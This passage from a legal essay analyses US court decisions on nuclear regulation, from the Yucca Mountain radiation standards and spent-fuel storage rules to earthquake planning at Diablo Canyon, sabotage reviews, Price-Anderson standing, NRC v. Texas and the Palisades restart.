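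On the remaining technical disputes, the D.C. Circuit deferred heavily to the EPA. The agency had placed its hypothetical neighbour about 18 kilometres south of the repository, and Nevada argued that people might live closer. The EPA replied that nearer the mountain the water lay too deep for farmers to pump at a profit. It said that anyone living there would drink more contaminated water but would receive a lower dose overall, because they would not eat crops grown with it. This assumes that the economics of irrigation will not change for 10,000 years. Tatel called this assumption "odd", but Nevada had not challenged it, and he accepted the EPA's conclusion.

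Nevada also objected that the NRC had dropped an older rule requiring each barrier, such as the rock or the canisters, to meet its own minimum standard. The NRC now wanted to judge the repository as a whole. The judges allowed the change because the NRC had explained it, citing 15 years of experience with the older rule, better models of whole repositories, and the Academy's criticism of the separate tests.

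Both sides welcomed the ruling. According to Physics Today's *Court Rules Against 10 000-Year Radiation Safety Standard at Yucca Mountain*, the energy secretary was "pleased" that the choice of site had survived, while Nevada's attorney general said the project was "stopped in its tracks".

The replacement, EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), keeps the limit at 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years, then raises it to 100 millirem a year until a million years after disposal. The higher limit is about a third of what an average American receives from natural sources. It covers the period in which the Academy expected the highest doses, but before the lawsuit that period had no limit. In its licence application, the Department of Energy forecast a peak of about 2 millirem a year. If that forecast is right, the repository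 could easily pass the longer test that the EPA had called impractical.

### An order to finish the review

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act gave the NRC three years to decide on the application, or four if it explained the delay. The department applied in June 2008 and tried to withdraw the application in 2010, but a licensing board refused. The commissioners split two to two over that refusal, then told the board to suspend the case because money was short. South Carolina and Washington, which hold large amounts of waste from making nuclear weapons, asked the D.C. Circuit for a writ of mandamus, an order that makes officials carry out a legal duty.

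The judges were slow to order the NRC to act. In 2011 they warned that an order would probably follow if the agency missed its deadline. In August 2012 they put a second request on hold to see whether Congress would settle the matter in the next budget. Congress did not settle it, and in August 2013 the D.C. Circuit (2013) ordered the NRC, by two votes to one, to resume its review in *In re Aiken County*. The NRC still had money that Congress had given it for the review, at least $11.1 million according to Cane's case summary, *In re Aiken County*. The majority found that the agency was "simply flouting the law", as Epifani, McBride and Gutherz reported in *Yucca Mountain Litigation Saga Update* (2013).

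Judge Kavanaugh wrote for the court that an agency may not ignore a statute because it dislikes the policy or guesses that Congress will provide no more money. Chief Judge Merrick Garland, dissenting, thought the order pointless because the remaining money would not come close to paying for a decision.

*Baltimore Gas* had no bearing on the case, because the NRC had stopped work before making a scientific judgment and so had none to defend. With the remaining money, the NRC's staff finished their safety report in January 2015 and found that the design met nearly all the requirements, including the EPA's limits for the full million years. They still advised against authorising construction, because the Department of Energy did not hold the necessary land and water rights. The hearings never resumed, so Garland was right that the order would not produce a decision, but it did lead the staff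 to complete the technical assessment that the suspension had delayed.

### What if there is never a repository?

In December 2010, months after the Department of Energy tried to abandon Yucca Mountain, the NRC updated its waste-confidence findings. It replaced the expected date for a repository with a statement that one would be available "when necessary". It also doubled the period for which it considered storing fuel at a plant safe. Four states, an Indian community beside the Prairie Island plant, and several environmental groups sued.

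The NRC argued that the update needed no environmental review because it did not license anything. Chief Judge David Sentelle (2012), in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, disagreed because the update's findings settled part of every later licensing decision. He cited *Calvert Cliffs* for the rule that an agency must consider the environment at each important stage. The NRC therefore had to write either an environmental impact statement or a shorter assessment that justified a finding of no significant impact. The NRC said its update amounted to the shorter assessment.

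Sentelle found the assessment inadequate. The NRC had "reasonable assurance" that a repository would open in time, but he thought this fell far short of showing that failure was too unlikely to matter. The agency therefore had to study what would happen if the fuel stayed at the plants for good. The NRC answered that Table S-3 already covered the effects of waste, but Sentelle pointed out that the table was based on the assumption that a repository exists.

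The NRC's answer was also circular. The Supreme Court had accepted the table in 1983 partly because the NRC was examining the prospects for disposal in the waste-confidence proceeding, and the agency was now citing the table to defend the result of that proceeding. In 2012 Bazelon's former court unanimously agreed with his 1982 complaint that the NRC was leaving out the risk of never having a repository.

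Sentelle found a different fault in the NRC's assessment of leaks from the storage pools. Several pools had leaked into groundwater, and the NRC reasoned that future leaks would do no significant harm because past leaks had a negligible effect on health. Sentelle replied that the past leaks might have been harmless because of where they happened, or through "sheer luck", and that the NRC had to look at what another 30 years of storage would add. The agency also relied on recent improvements and its own inspections, but Sentelle thought the improvements were untested and that having inspectors "on duty" did not amount to a scientific finding.

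If a spent-fuel pool loses its water, the fuel can overheat and catch fire, and the smoke could contaminate a large area. The NRC had studied the probability of such a fire at length and found it very low, but it had not studied the consequences. Sentelle held that an agency can skip studying the consequences only when the probability is effectively zero. Otherwise it must "put the weights on both sides of the scale". For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 million loss has an expected cost of one dollar, but the same chance of a $500 billion loss has an expected cost of $500,000, so the probability alone does not show how large the expected harm is. Sentelle also rejected the challengers' claim that any chance above zero requires a full impact statement, since the expected harm might still be trivial.

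Sentelle quoted O'Connor's phrase "most deferential" and concluded that the NRC had not done "a thorough enough analysis here to merit our deference". That conclusion is easy to accept for the fires and the missing repository, because the NRC had given no estimate of the consequences for a court to defer to. The ruling on leaks is the closest that any of these courts came to rejecting a scientific prediction, since Sentelle refused to accept the NRC's prediction that future leaks would be harmless. But he objected to the reasoning, in terms that anyone could follow, and offered no estimate of his own. The NRC could reach the same conclusion again if it found better evidence. In *Baltimore Gas*, by contrast, the commissioners had set out how water might enter the repository, and nobody seriously disputed that a leak was unlikely.

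The NRC had argued that the court should defer to its forecast that the political obstacles to a repository would not last. Sentelle wrote that he shared the challengers' "considerable skepticism" about this, but that he did not have to decide whether an agency's reading of politics deserves deference.

### Storage without an end date

Unlike Leventhal, Sentelle cancelled the finding he sent back to the NRC. So in August 2012 the NRC stopped issuing final decisions on new reactors and licence renewals that depended on the finding, according to the National Law Review's *Nuclear Regulator Announces Temporary Suspension of Licensing Decisions* (2012). The staff continued to review applications, and owners who had applied for renewal in time could keep running their reactors on the old licences. The halt lasted until the NRC adopted a new rule in August 2014.

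The NRC supported its Continued Storage Rule with a full environmental impact statement. The statement covers storage for the 60 years after a reactor's licence expires, for the century after that, and indefinitely. It assumes that companies will move the fuel from pools into dry steel and concrete casks within the first 60 years, and that somebody will replace the casks every 100 years and always guard them.

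The states and NRDC sued again and lost in the D.C. Circuit in *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016), another Sentelle opinion. Their best evidence came from the NRC's own statement. The agency had based its pool-fire estimates on two sites, one in Virginia with about 300 people per square mile around it and one near Lake Michigan with 860. It admitted that a fire could do more harm in a more crowded area, and New York's Indian Point plant was about 25 miles from New York City. The earthquake data covered only about 70% of reactor sites.

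Sentelle accepted that the figures did not describe the worst case, but he held that an analysis of risks "essentially common" to all plants must be thorough but need not be perfect. People near an unusual site could ask the NRC to waive the rule, and he expected the agency to take such requests seriously. The D.C. Circuit (2026) cited his test in a case about licence renewals. The NRC now treats 59 of the 80 environmental issues in such renewals as common to all plants.

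The NRC had still not put a number on the chance that there will never be a repository, but it discussed the chance in words and described the effects of storing the fuel indefinitely. The D.C. Circuit found this sufficient, noting that NRDC had not suggested how anyone could calculate the number. That seems fair, because a figure for the likelihood that Congress will agree on a site would be little more than a guess, and the consequences matter more than the number once the agency has described them.

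The assumption of permanent guards is much harder to defend. The NRC conceded that losing control of the fuel would be "catastrophic" but called the chance "remote", partly because the casks are so visible that a government would be unlikely to abandon them. Sentelle found the assumption "both reasonable and necessary". In the Yucca Mountain case, however, the court had noted that the Academy could not say how long guards and warning signs would last. The Academy had also said that human activity could be forecast with confidence for a few hundred years at most. The NRC's expertise in casks does not extend to how long governments survive. Sentelle had left open in 2012 whether courts should defer to political forecasts, and he accepted this one without returning to the question.

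The new rule also weakened the NRC's promise to stop licensing reactors if the commissioners lost confidence in disposal, a promise that had helped the agency in *Baltimore Gas*. Once the commissioners had concluded that fuel could stay at the surface indefinitely, the lack of a repository gave them much less reason to stop licensing. The lack of a repository also encouraged companies to propose private storage sites, including one in Texas that led to a dispute over who may sue the NRC.

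Judge Tamm had predicted that the agency would add to the file and adopt the same rule again. The NRC's response to its 2012 defeat broadly fits that prediction, since licensing resumed on much the same terms. But Bazelon's defence of the exercise also has some force, because the 2014 statement includes estimates of what a pool fire could do to people living near a plant, which the NRC had left out in 2010.

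## Earthquakes, severe accidents and attacks: how courts treated improbable disasters

Under Sentelle's 2012 ruling, the NRC may skip analyzing an accident's consequences only if the accident's probability is shown to be effectively zero. In earlier disputes, the agency sometimes cited evidence that a disaster was very unlikely, sometimes declined to examine the risk, and sometimes argued that nobody could calculate the odds. Judges usually accepted the evidence and rejected refusals to examine the risk, but they disagreed about risks that the NRC called impossible to measure.

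In 1971 the AEC sorted reactor accidents into nine classes and left the worst, Class Nine, out of its environmental statements. It thought these accidents, which included core melts that released radiation, were too unlikely to discuss. The D.C. Circuit accepted the omission in 1975, in a case where the opponents did not dispute the low probability. Three years later a review group appointed by the NRC reported that it could not tell whether the agency's main estimates of accident probability were too high or too low, and that their margins of error were much wider than stated. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Accident Considerations Under the National Environmental Policy Act*, a policy of June 1980, brought core melts into future environmental statements but generally did not reopen finished ones.

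### A fault three miles from Diablo Canyon

One of the finished statements covered Diablo Canyon, on the Californian coast. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) had begun building two reactors there, believing the nearest significant earthquake fault was 18 to 20 miles away. Companies exploring for oil then found the Hosgri Fault within three miles of the site. The AEC let construction continue while it re-examined the design. In September 1981 the NRC issued a licence to load fuel, and less than a week later it emerged that designers had mixed up some of the blueprints. The agency suspended the licence, and engineers spent more than two million hours checking and altering the plant before the NRC approved full power in August 1984.

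A local group, Mothers for Peace, and other opponents challenged the licence. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1984), Judge Wilkey of the D.C. Circuit held that the NRC did not have to add core melts to the environmental statement, because it still reasonably believed them to be highly improbable. He noted that the review group had not shown the odds to be high, and that Three Mile Island had released little radiation. But the review group had not shown the odds to be low either. Wilkey gave almost no weight to its finding that the margins of error were much too narrow, although that finding was a reason to trust a low estimate less.

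All three judges agreed on that point, but they split over emergency plans. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had required, for every operating licence, "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. Mothers for Peace wanted a hearing on how an earthquake would affect an evacuation, but the commissioners refused. They said the plant could withstand an earthquake of magnitude 7.5, the strongest they ever expected there, and that a damaging earthquake was unlikely to coincide with an accident with another cause. They added that the emergency plan already allowed for heavy fog, which could lengthen an evacuation to about ten hours, and would be flexible enough to help after an earthquake too.

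### One in 35,750,000

Wilkey upheld the refusal, and Judge Patricia Wald dissented. The full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and upheld the NRC five to four in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1986). Judge Robert Bork wrote that an agency's reading of its own regulation controls unless it is plainly inconsistent with the wording, and that this regulation did not mention earthquakes.

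The NRC put the chance of an accident serious enough to require sheltering or evacuation at 1 in 100,000 a year. An earthquake as strong as engineers thought the plant might experience in its working life would occur at most once every 275 years. From these figures, Bork calculated a 1 in 35,750,000 chance that both would happen in the same week during 40 years of operation. He compared this to a meteorite hitting the plant.

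Wald replied that an emergency plan assumes an accident has already happened. Similarly, an officer equipping lifeboats for a winter crossing needs to know how cold the sea will be, without discounting that for the small chance of sinking. The table applies both approaches to four events, using frequencies from the two opinions.

| Event | Frequency | Chance of it in the week of an accident | Chance of both in one week over 40 years |
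|---|---|---|---|
| Severe blizzard (Wald's example) | Once in 10 years | 1 in 520 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Hundred-year flood | Once in 100 years | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 13 million |
| Bork's earthquake | Once in 275 years | 1 in 14,300 | 1 in 36 million |
| Magnitude 5 earthquake | 45 in 50 years | 1 in 58 | 1 in 144,000 |

Bork's method makes every event look negligible, including the blizzards and floods that the NRC did consider. Wald's approach is the right one for planning, but her conclusion is not clearly right, because a chance of 1 in 14,300 is still small. Bork could fairly say that thick fog, which settles on the site about 88 days a year, deserves attention first. He also pointed out that Wald would let the NRC ignore some events, so the judges were disagreeing about which ones it could ignore.

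Nobody had established which earthquakes mattered. Whether a magnitude 5 earthquake blocks a road depends on where it strikes. PG&E had commissioned a report on this at the request of the NRC's staff, and tried to put it in evidence. The chairman of the licensing board answered, "We will not permit any evidence regarding earthquakes in this hearing." The board later admitted one part of the report, on evacuation times, with every reference to earthquakes blacked out. Bork relied instead on a public catalogue that listed only four earthquakes near San Luis Obispo since 1830. Wald objected that the catalogue was not in the record, and that the record contained the much higher frequency in the last row of the table.

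She also objected that the commissioners had never done Bork's calculation, which used figures from their staff and PG&E. They had written only that damaging earthquakes were infrequent, without saying how frequent an event had to be to count. Her objection is strong because, under *State Farm*, a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. The D.C. Circuit judges had themselves assembled much of the technical estimate to which they appeared to defer.

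The calculation also assumes that the earthquake and the accident are independent. If earthquakes caused even one in ten of the serious accidents at such a plant, one emergency in ten would begin with damaged roads and telephone lines. Bork treated the probability of this as zero because the opponents had not challenged the plant's seismic design on appeal. Wald answered that the NRC had introduced emergency planning because designs sometimes fail. In March 2011 an earthquake and the tsunami it caused led to three core melts at Fukushima in Japan, and the earthquake also damaged roads and communications. Even Wald's approach would not fully cover such a case, since she agreed that the NRC could ignore earthquakes stronger than 7.5.

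In December 1984 the NRC proposed writing the exclusion of earthquakes into its regulations. The commissioners decided in October 1986 that this was unnecessary, according to the NRC's *Issue 88 Earthquakes and Emergency Planning*. Mothers for Peace had more success in September 1986 with its challenge to a plan to store more spent fuel in Diablo Canyon's pools. The Environmental Law Reporter's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) records that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found the NRC had broken its own regulations by allowing the change without a prior hearing.

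### The closed meeting

The opponents believed that the commissioners had refused the earthquake hearing to avoid delaying the plant, and asked the judges to read the transcripts of a closed meeting. Representative Richard Ottinger, who chaired a House subcommittee that oversaw the NRC, had read them. Four days before the court heard argument in 1984, he wrote that the NRC's brief seriously misstated what the commissioners had done. He said the commissioners had known the evidence was insufficient and had relied on material outside the record. Commissioner Asselstine, who had voted against the licence, agreed. The NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, denied any abuse.

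Bork refused to read the transcripts. He thought commissioners would stop speaking frankly if they expected judges to read their discussions, and that judges would not want anyone reading theirs. He required independent evidence of bad faith first: "We will not examine the transcripts to determine if we may examine the transcripts." Judge Abner Mikva supplied the fifth vote but rejected this rule, so only four of the nine judges endorsed it. He compared it to a bank that lends only to people who do not need loans. He would have let judges read transcripts privately after a specific and well-supported allegation, but thought the opponents had not made one. Wald had wanted to read the transcripts in 1984, but by 1986 she thought the Commission's decision was so poorly supported that she did not need to.

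His concern about frankness is reasonable, and a commissioner who loses a vote can always find something suspicious in what colleagues said. But the written decision contained no calculation of the odds, and the transcripts might have shown whether the commissioners had considered one. When judges defer to an estimate because of the agency's expertise, they have some reason to check that its experts actually made the estimate.

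### Safety before cost

Guarding against a disaster that the NRC takes seriously may still be expensive. In 1985 the agency adopted a rule that it would order "backfits", changes to reactors it had already licensed, only if they substantially increased safety and the benefit justified the cost. The rule made exceptions for changes needed to prevent undue risk, but the NRC told the court that it would weigh costs whenever it revised its view of what risk was undue.

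Mikva struck the rule down in the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). He read the Atomic Energy Act as setting two levels of protection. The NRC must ensure "adequate protection" of the public, and may not consider cost when defining or enforcing that standard. It may also order precautions beyond that minimum, and for those it may weigh costs against benefits as strictly as it likes.

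The section of the Act on adequate protection mentions health and safety but not money, and Mikva noted that Congress had written cost-benefit tests into other laws as early as 1936. He also relied on the Detroit breeder case, in which Brennan had reassured the unions that the AEC could not consider what the company had already spent. The AEC had taken the same view in 1973, when it wrote that a plant "is no safer because it is needed". Mikva treated the issue as a question of what the statute meant and did not defer to the NRC's current position. Judge Stephen Williams agreed with sending the rule back but thought the discussion of the minimum unnecessary because he saw no disagreement about it between the two sides.

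The ruling prevents the NRC from openly accepting an inadequate plant because repairs would be expensive. It does less to limit how the agency defines "adequate", which Mikva said would almost certainly not mean zero risk. Commissioners who dislike an expensive precaution can decide plants are adequately safe without it, then reject it on cost. The NRC revised the rule in 1988 to keep costs out of decisions about adequate protection, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the new version, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989) notes.

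### Limerick: a policy in place of a finding

Severe accidents raised this issue of what counts as adequate. The NRC's 1985 *Policy Statement on Severe Reactor Accidents Regarding Future Designs and Existing Plants* concluded that existing plants posed "no undue risk" and said that licensing hearings should not consider extra equipment to limit the harm from a core melt.

Limerick Ecology Action, a citizens' group, wanted a hearing on such equipment at the Limerick plant, 25 miles from Philadelphia. One option was a filtered vent, which releases gas through a filter before pressure can burst the reactor building. Some European countries had adopted these vents, and the NRC had already studied what similar measures would cost at Limerick. The agency's appeal board nevertheless refused to consider them because of the policy statement.

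The Third Circuit (1989) ruled for the group. Judge Edward Becker found that the NRC had treated its policy statement as binding when it refused the hearing, but then told the court that the statement was not binding and that opponents had been free to challenge it. An agency that relies on a nonbinding policy must justify it anew in each case. The NRC had not done so, and Becker gave the statement no deference.

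The NRC could not rely on *Baltimore Gas*, because that case concerned a rule, not a policy statement, and involved a single repository for every plant. Becker pointed out that the harm from a core melt, by contrast, depends on how many people live nearby. The NRC expected about seven million people to live within 50 miles of Limerick by 2000, but its policy statement took no account of that.

The NRC's lawyers also argued that severe accidents were too "remote and speculative" for NEPA to cover. Becker replied that neither the appeal board nor the commissioners had made such a finding, and that he would not make one for them on a subject at the frontiers of science. That phrase of O'Connor's usually helps an agency, but Becker used it as a reason for a court not to supply a missing scientific judgment. Bork had been much more willing to supply one. Becker also doubted that the NRC could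 have made the finding, since it had spent $50 million studying severe accidents. Asselstine had cited an agency estimate that there was an even chance of another accident at least as bad as Three Mile Island within 20 years. With about a hundred reactors running, that is roughly 1 in 3,000 per reactor per year, which is hard to call remote, although many such accidents might release little radiation.

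The victory did not change the plant much. In August 1989 the NRC published a supplement evaluating the extra equipment, and found no significant new information bearing on the licence. But the ruling did change the agency's practice. NRC staff later acknowledged in a paper that it had effectively required the study at Limerick, and recorded that the agency had since considered such measures for other plants.

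### Attacks that nobody can predict

The Limerick group had also asked the NRC to consider sabotage, but it lost on this point. The agency used probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers model sequences of failures and estimate how likely each is. The staff said that existing methods could not estimate the risk of sabotage, and the appeal board added that nobody can forecast sabotage like "the next high tide". Becker accepted this because the group had not produced enough evidence that anyone could estimate the risk.

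With this answer, he put the burden of supplying the missing number on the opponents, whereas on severe accidents he had put it on the agency. One difference is that the NRC had explained why it could not estimate the risk of sabotage. But its staff had also judged that the extra risk lay "within the uncertainties" of their figures for other accidents, which is a rough estimate of the risk's size. It is hard to see how they could make such an estimate if they had no means of measuring the risk.

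After the attacks of September 2001, Mothers for Peace raised the issue again over a new storage facility for spent fuel at Diablo Canyon. The commissioners refused to consider an attack under NEPA. They argued that an attack was too far removed from their licensing decision, that nobody could determine its probability, that NEPA did not require worst-case studies, and that a public review was the wrong place to discuss security secrets.

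Judge Sidney Thomas rejected all four reasons in the Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006). He thought the NRC could assess the risk of an attack qualitatively even if it could not quantify it, as it already did when deciding how plants should protect themselves. Secrecy might limit what the agency published, but it did not excuse it from doing the study. He also found it inconsistent to call attacks remote and speculative while working so hard to prevent them. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because people sensibly guard against unlikely events when the harm would be great. It still counts against the NRC, since great harm is also a reason to study the consequences.

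PG&E asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. In its brief opposing review, *Pacific Gas Elec Co v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace*, the Department of Justice framed one issue as whether NEPA covers a risk "not sufficiently quantifiable to be meaningful". The justices declined the case in 2007 without answering that question.

New Jersey then argued that the NRC had to consider an attack from the air before it renewed the Oyster Creek plant's licence for 20 years. The Third Circuit disagreed on 31 March 2009. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) explained that this put it in conflict with the Ninth Circuit. The judges relied on Rehnquist's causal test from the Three Mile Island case. They reasoned that an attack would cause damage only if somebody else committed a crime and the government bodies responsible for preventing it failed to do so, which made the licence renewal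 too distant a cause. They also noted that the NRC had studied severe accidents at plants in general and concluded that the effects of an attack would be no worse.

Thomas had read Rehnquist's test more narrowly. On his reading, Rehnquist was asking whether a physical change had caused the residents' illness, and nobody doubts that radiation from a damaged fuel store would harm people physically. This seems the better reading, particularly because Rehnquist himself had treated actual accidents separately. A human act in the causal chain cannot be decisive either, because operators' mistakes contributed to Three Mile Island and the NRC studies accidents of that kind. The Third Circuit could answer that a crime differs from a mistake, but a crime that the NRC requires every plant to prepare for is foreseeable. The court's other ground, that the NRC had already studied comparable damage, is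 more convincing and does not depend on the causal test.

After 2009 the NRC considered attacks in its environmental reviews only for sites in the western states. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the Ninth Circuit applied the 2006 ruling to the redevelopment of a Navy site in San Diego and found that the Navy had looked hard enough at the risk of an attack.

The NRC's staff then wrote the study Mothers for Peace had sought, a supplementary assessment of the fuel store, and again found no significant impact. The group asked for a closed hearing to examine the security information behind that finding. In the Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011), Judge Thomas held that the agency did not have to share the information, and accepted the assessment as adequate. Outsiders could therefore give only part of the agency's reasoning the scrutiny that Bazelon had wanted.

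## Duke Power, NRC v. Texas and Palisades: who may bring a challenge

Mothers for Peace often lost, but judges examined its arguments about earthquakes and sabotage. Many opponents of nuclear projects never get a court to consider their arguments. To sue in federal court, a challenger needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. To contest an NRC licence in court, the challenger must usually also have been a party to the agency's proceeding, and the NRC decides who is a party.

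### Warm lakes and a $560 million cap

Standing is hard to establish for people who fear a nuclear accident, because most of them will never suffer one. In Duke Power (1978), the Supreme Court held that a group of people living near nuclear plants had standing, but it did not decide whether the risk of an accident alone was enough.

The neighbours were challenging the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Insurers would not cover the full cost of a disaster, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without cover, so Congress capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, of which the government would originally supply $500 million. A 1957 study for the AEC estimated that the worst accident it considered would cause $7 billion in property damage.

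The Carolina Environmental Study Group sued together with a labour union and 40 people who lived near two plants that Duke Power was building, according to Quimbee's *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* They argued that the Act would deprive them of property without due process, because victims of a large accident might recover only a few cents for each dollar they lost. A federal trial judge agreed and declared the cap unconstitutional.

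The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978). Chief Justice Warren Burger, who had dissented in the Detroit breeder case as an appeals judge, first held that the neighbours had standing. Even in normal operation, the plants would discharge warm water into two nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation. The trial judge had also found, based partly on what the industry had told Congress, that Duke Power probably could not finish the plants without the cap. On that reasoning, the cap would cause the lakes to warm, and striking it down would probably prevent that warming. Because these effects were enough for standing, Burger did not need to decide whether the risk of an accident was itself an injury.

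Warm water was an odd basis for standing, because the neighbours were complaining about compensation after a meltdown. Justice Potter Stewart thought plaintiffs should not get standing merely because winning would remove an unrelated injury. He and two other justices would have dismissed the suit. One of them, Stevens, thought the majority was advising the country on an important subject, which was not the Court's job. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Jumps Standing Hurdles to Uphold Price-Anderson Act* (1978) suggested that the decision might matter more for what the Court had avoided by upholding the Act than for its result.

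Burger then upheld the cap. He treated the Act as ordinary economic regulation, which needs only a rational basis, and he accepted encouraging private companies to build reactors as that basis. Any figure would have been somewhat arbitrary, because nobody could know what an accident would cost. He thought it very unlikely that an accident would cost more than the cap, and Congress had promised to take whatever further action was necessary if one did. In return for the cap, the neighbours got a guaranteed fund and, after a serious accident, compensation without having to prove that the company was at fault. Without the Act, they might have won larger judgments, but the company might have been unable to pay them.

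The point about bankruptcy is persuasive. The low odds are a weaker reason, because the cap matters only once a large accident has happened. A promise by one Congress also does not bind the next. The accident at Three Mile Island came nine months after the Duke Power decision, and insurers paid about $70 million for it, well within the limit. Compensation for the Fukushima accident of 2011 has passed 10 trillion yen, more than a hundred times the 1978 cap. Congress has since raised the American limit to roughly $16 billion, and the owners of other reactors would have to contribute most of that after an accident.

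### What the NRC asks of a challenger

Challengers who live near a reactor now rarely fail because they can't show an injury. In reactor licensing cases, the NRC generally presumes that anyone living within about 50 miles has standing. It also requires challengers to submit at least one "contention", a specific objection backed by enough information to show a genuine dispute about a material issue of law or fact. They must do this at the start, before any hearing and without access to the company's internal documents.

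The NRC tightened this requirement in 1989 to stop licensing boards from spending months on vague complaints, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the new rules in 1990. If a board refuses to admit a contention, the case can end before anyone tests the evidence, and the challenger may also be unable to ask a court to review the licence.

### A storage site in the Texas oilfields

In 2018 Interim Storage Partners applied to store spent fuel above ground in Andrews County, Texas, more than 300 miles from the nearest nuclear plant. It planned to take at least 5,000 tonnes and possibly 40,000. Fasken Land and Minerals, which grazes cattle and runs oil and gas wells in the region, asked for a hearing. The licensing board heard two days of argument on the hearing requests and denied Fasken's. The D.C. Circuit upheld the denial in a short unpublished order. Texas never asked for a hearing, but both it and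 Fasken commented on the draft environmental impact statement.

The NRC granted the licence in September 2021. Texas and Fasken sued in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, arguing that the NRC had no power to license private storage away from a reactor. The court agreed and cancelled the licence. It held that people could challenge an agency for acting entirely outside its powers even if they had not been parties to the agency's proceeding.

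The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion relied on the word "party". The APA lets any "person" aggrieved by an agency's action sue, but the Hobbs Act, which Congress passed four years later, lets only a "party aggrieved" do so. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a person whose interest may be affected by a licensing proceeding can ask for a hearing, and the NRC "shall admit any such person as a party". Kavanaugh concluded that nobody except the applicant is a party until the NRC admits them. He compared commenting on an environmental statement to filing a friend-of-the-court brief, which does not make its author a party to a lawsuit.

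Fasken could appeal the NRC's refusal to admit it, and it did so and lost. It had not argued in that appeal that the NRC's admission rules were unlawful, and Kavanaugh would not let it raise the point in a second court. He also rejected the Fifth Circuit's exception. In his view, it applies only when an agency violates a specific prohibition in a statute and Congress has provided no adequate route to a court. Otherwise, any challenger could avoid the Hobbs Act by presenting an ordinary legal argument as a claim under the exception.

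Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, answered that a licensing proceeding includes not only a hearing but also a safety review and an environmental review, and that the NRC could not issue the licence without both reviews. Texas and Fasken had joined the environmental review at the NRC's invitation, the agency had spent 173 pages summarising and answering public comments, and the licence incorporated the results. He thought this made Texas and Fasken parties. He also argued that giving an agency control over who can sue it would let "the fox guard the henhouse", so judges should not read a statute that way unless Congress says so clearly.

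Kavanaugh seems to have the better reading of "party". Under Gorsuch's, everyone with a stake who wrote a letter about the draft statement could have sued, whether or not they had asked for a hearing. Texas is also a poor example of exclusion, since it never asked to be admitted. But Gorsuch has a good point about the rest of the sentence, in which Congress told the NRC to admit anyone whose interest may be affected. The agency accepted that Fasken's interest might be affected, then refused to admit it because of a further requirement the agency had written itself. Kavanaugh's main answer was that Fasken had raised this too late, which does not show that the requirement is lawful.

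The Supreme Court did not decide whether the NRC may license private storage away from a reactor. Gorsuch thought it plainly may not, because the Nuclear Waste Policy Act provides for temporary storage only at reactors and on federal property. Kavanaugh replied that the NRC had claimed the power for about 50 years and that Congress had left the agency's 1980 regulations alone. Kavanaugh's reply is not binding, although it takes up nearly a third of his opinion, as The Regulatory Review's *A Merits Non-Dodge* points out.

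### A closed reactor in Michigan

Palisades, on the shore of Lake Michigan, is further along in reopening than the Crane plant at Three Mile Island. Its owner, Entergy, shut it in May 2022 and certified to the NRC that it had stopped operating for good and removed the fuel. Under the NRC's rules, a licence no longer authorises operation once the agency has recorded those certificates. Entergy sold the plant two weeks later to Holtec, a company that dismantles reactors, but Holtec soon decided to run it instead.

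Holtec asked for four amendments to the old operating licence, rather than a new licence, and for an exemption that would let it take the certificates back. The NRC may grant an exemption if it is lawful and creates no undue risk, and if at least one of six "special circumstances" applies. The agency's staff approved all five requests on 24 July 2025.

Five anti-nuclear groups had asked for a hearing, and the licensing board refused in two rulings that year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) upheld both in mid-2026. Some of the objections were poorly supported. The groups and their engineer, Arnie Gundersen, described Palisades as "one of the world's most decrepit" reactors, but the board found Gundersen's statements conclusory. To show a danger from earthquakes, the groups relied on a 19-year-old comment that referred to an expert's affidavit without including it. The NRC's own staff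 thought part of one objection, about climate change, deserved a hearing, but the board rejected that part too.

The board's reasoning was weaker on the exemption. One special circumstance that can justify an exemption is that applying the rule would not serve its purpose. The board reasoned that this rule sets out a process for closing reactors, so applying it would serve no purpose at a plant whose owner wanted to reopen it. By that reasoning, the rule would not bind any owner who wanted to reopen a plant. The commissioners improved the argument slightly by adding that the rule also makes clear which reactors may operate. They had a stronger basis anyway, because Holtec had separately claimed that an exemption was in the public interest, and the groups had not challenged the board's reasoning on that claim.

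The groups' broadest argument was that no regulation provides for reopening a closed reactor, so Holtec needed a new licence and a full environmental impact statement. The board called this an attack on NRC policy, which challengers cannot make in an individual case. The commissioners had set out the policy in 2021, when they rejected a member of the public's request for an explicit rule on restarts because existing rules were sufficient and nothing prohibited a restart. So the groups could not dispute the policy before the board in the first case where it mattered. The commissioners did defend it at some length in their 2026 order, citing guidance from 2000 that left restarts to case-by-case decisions.

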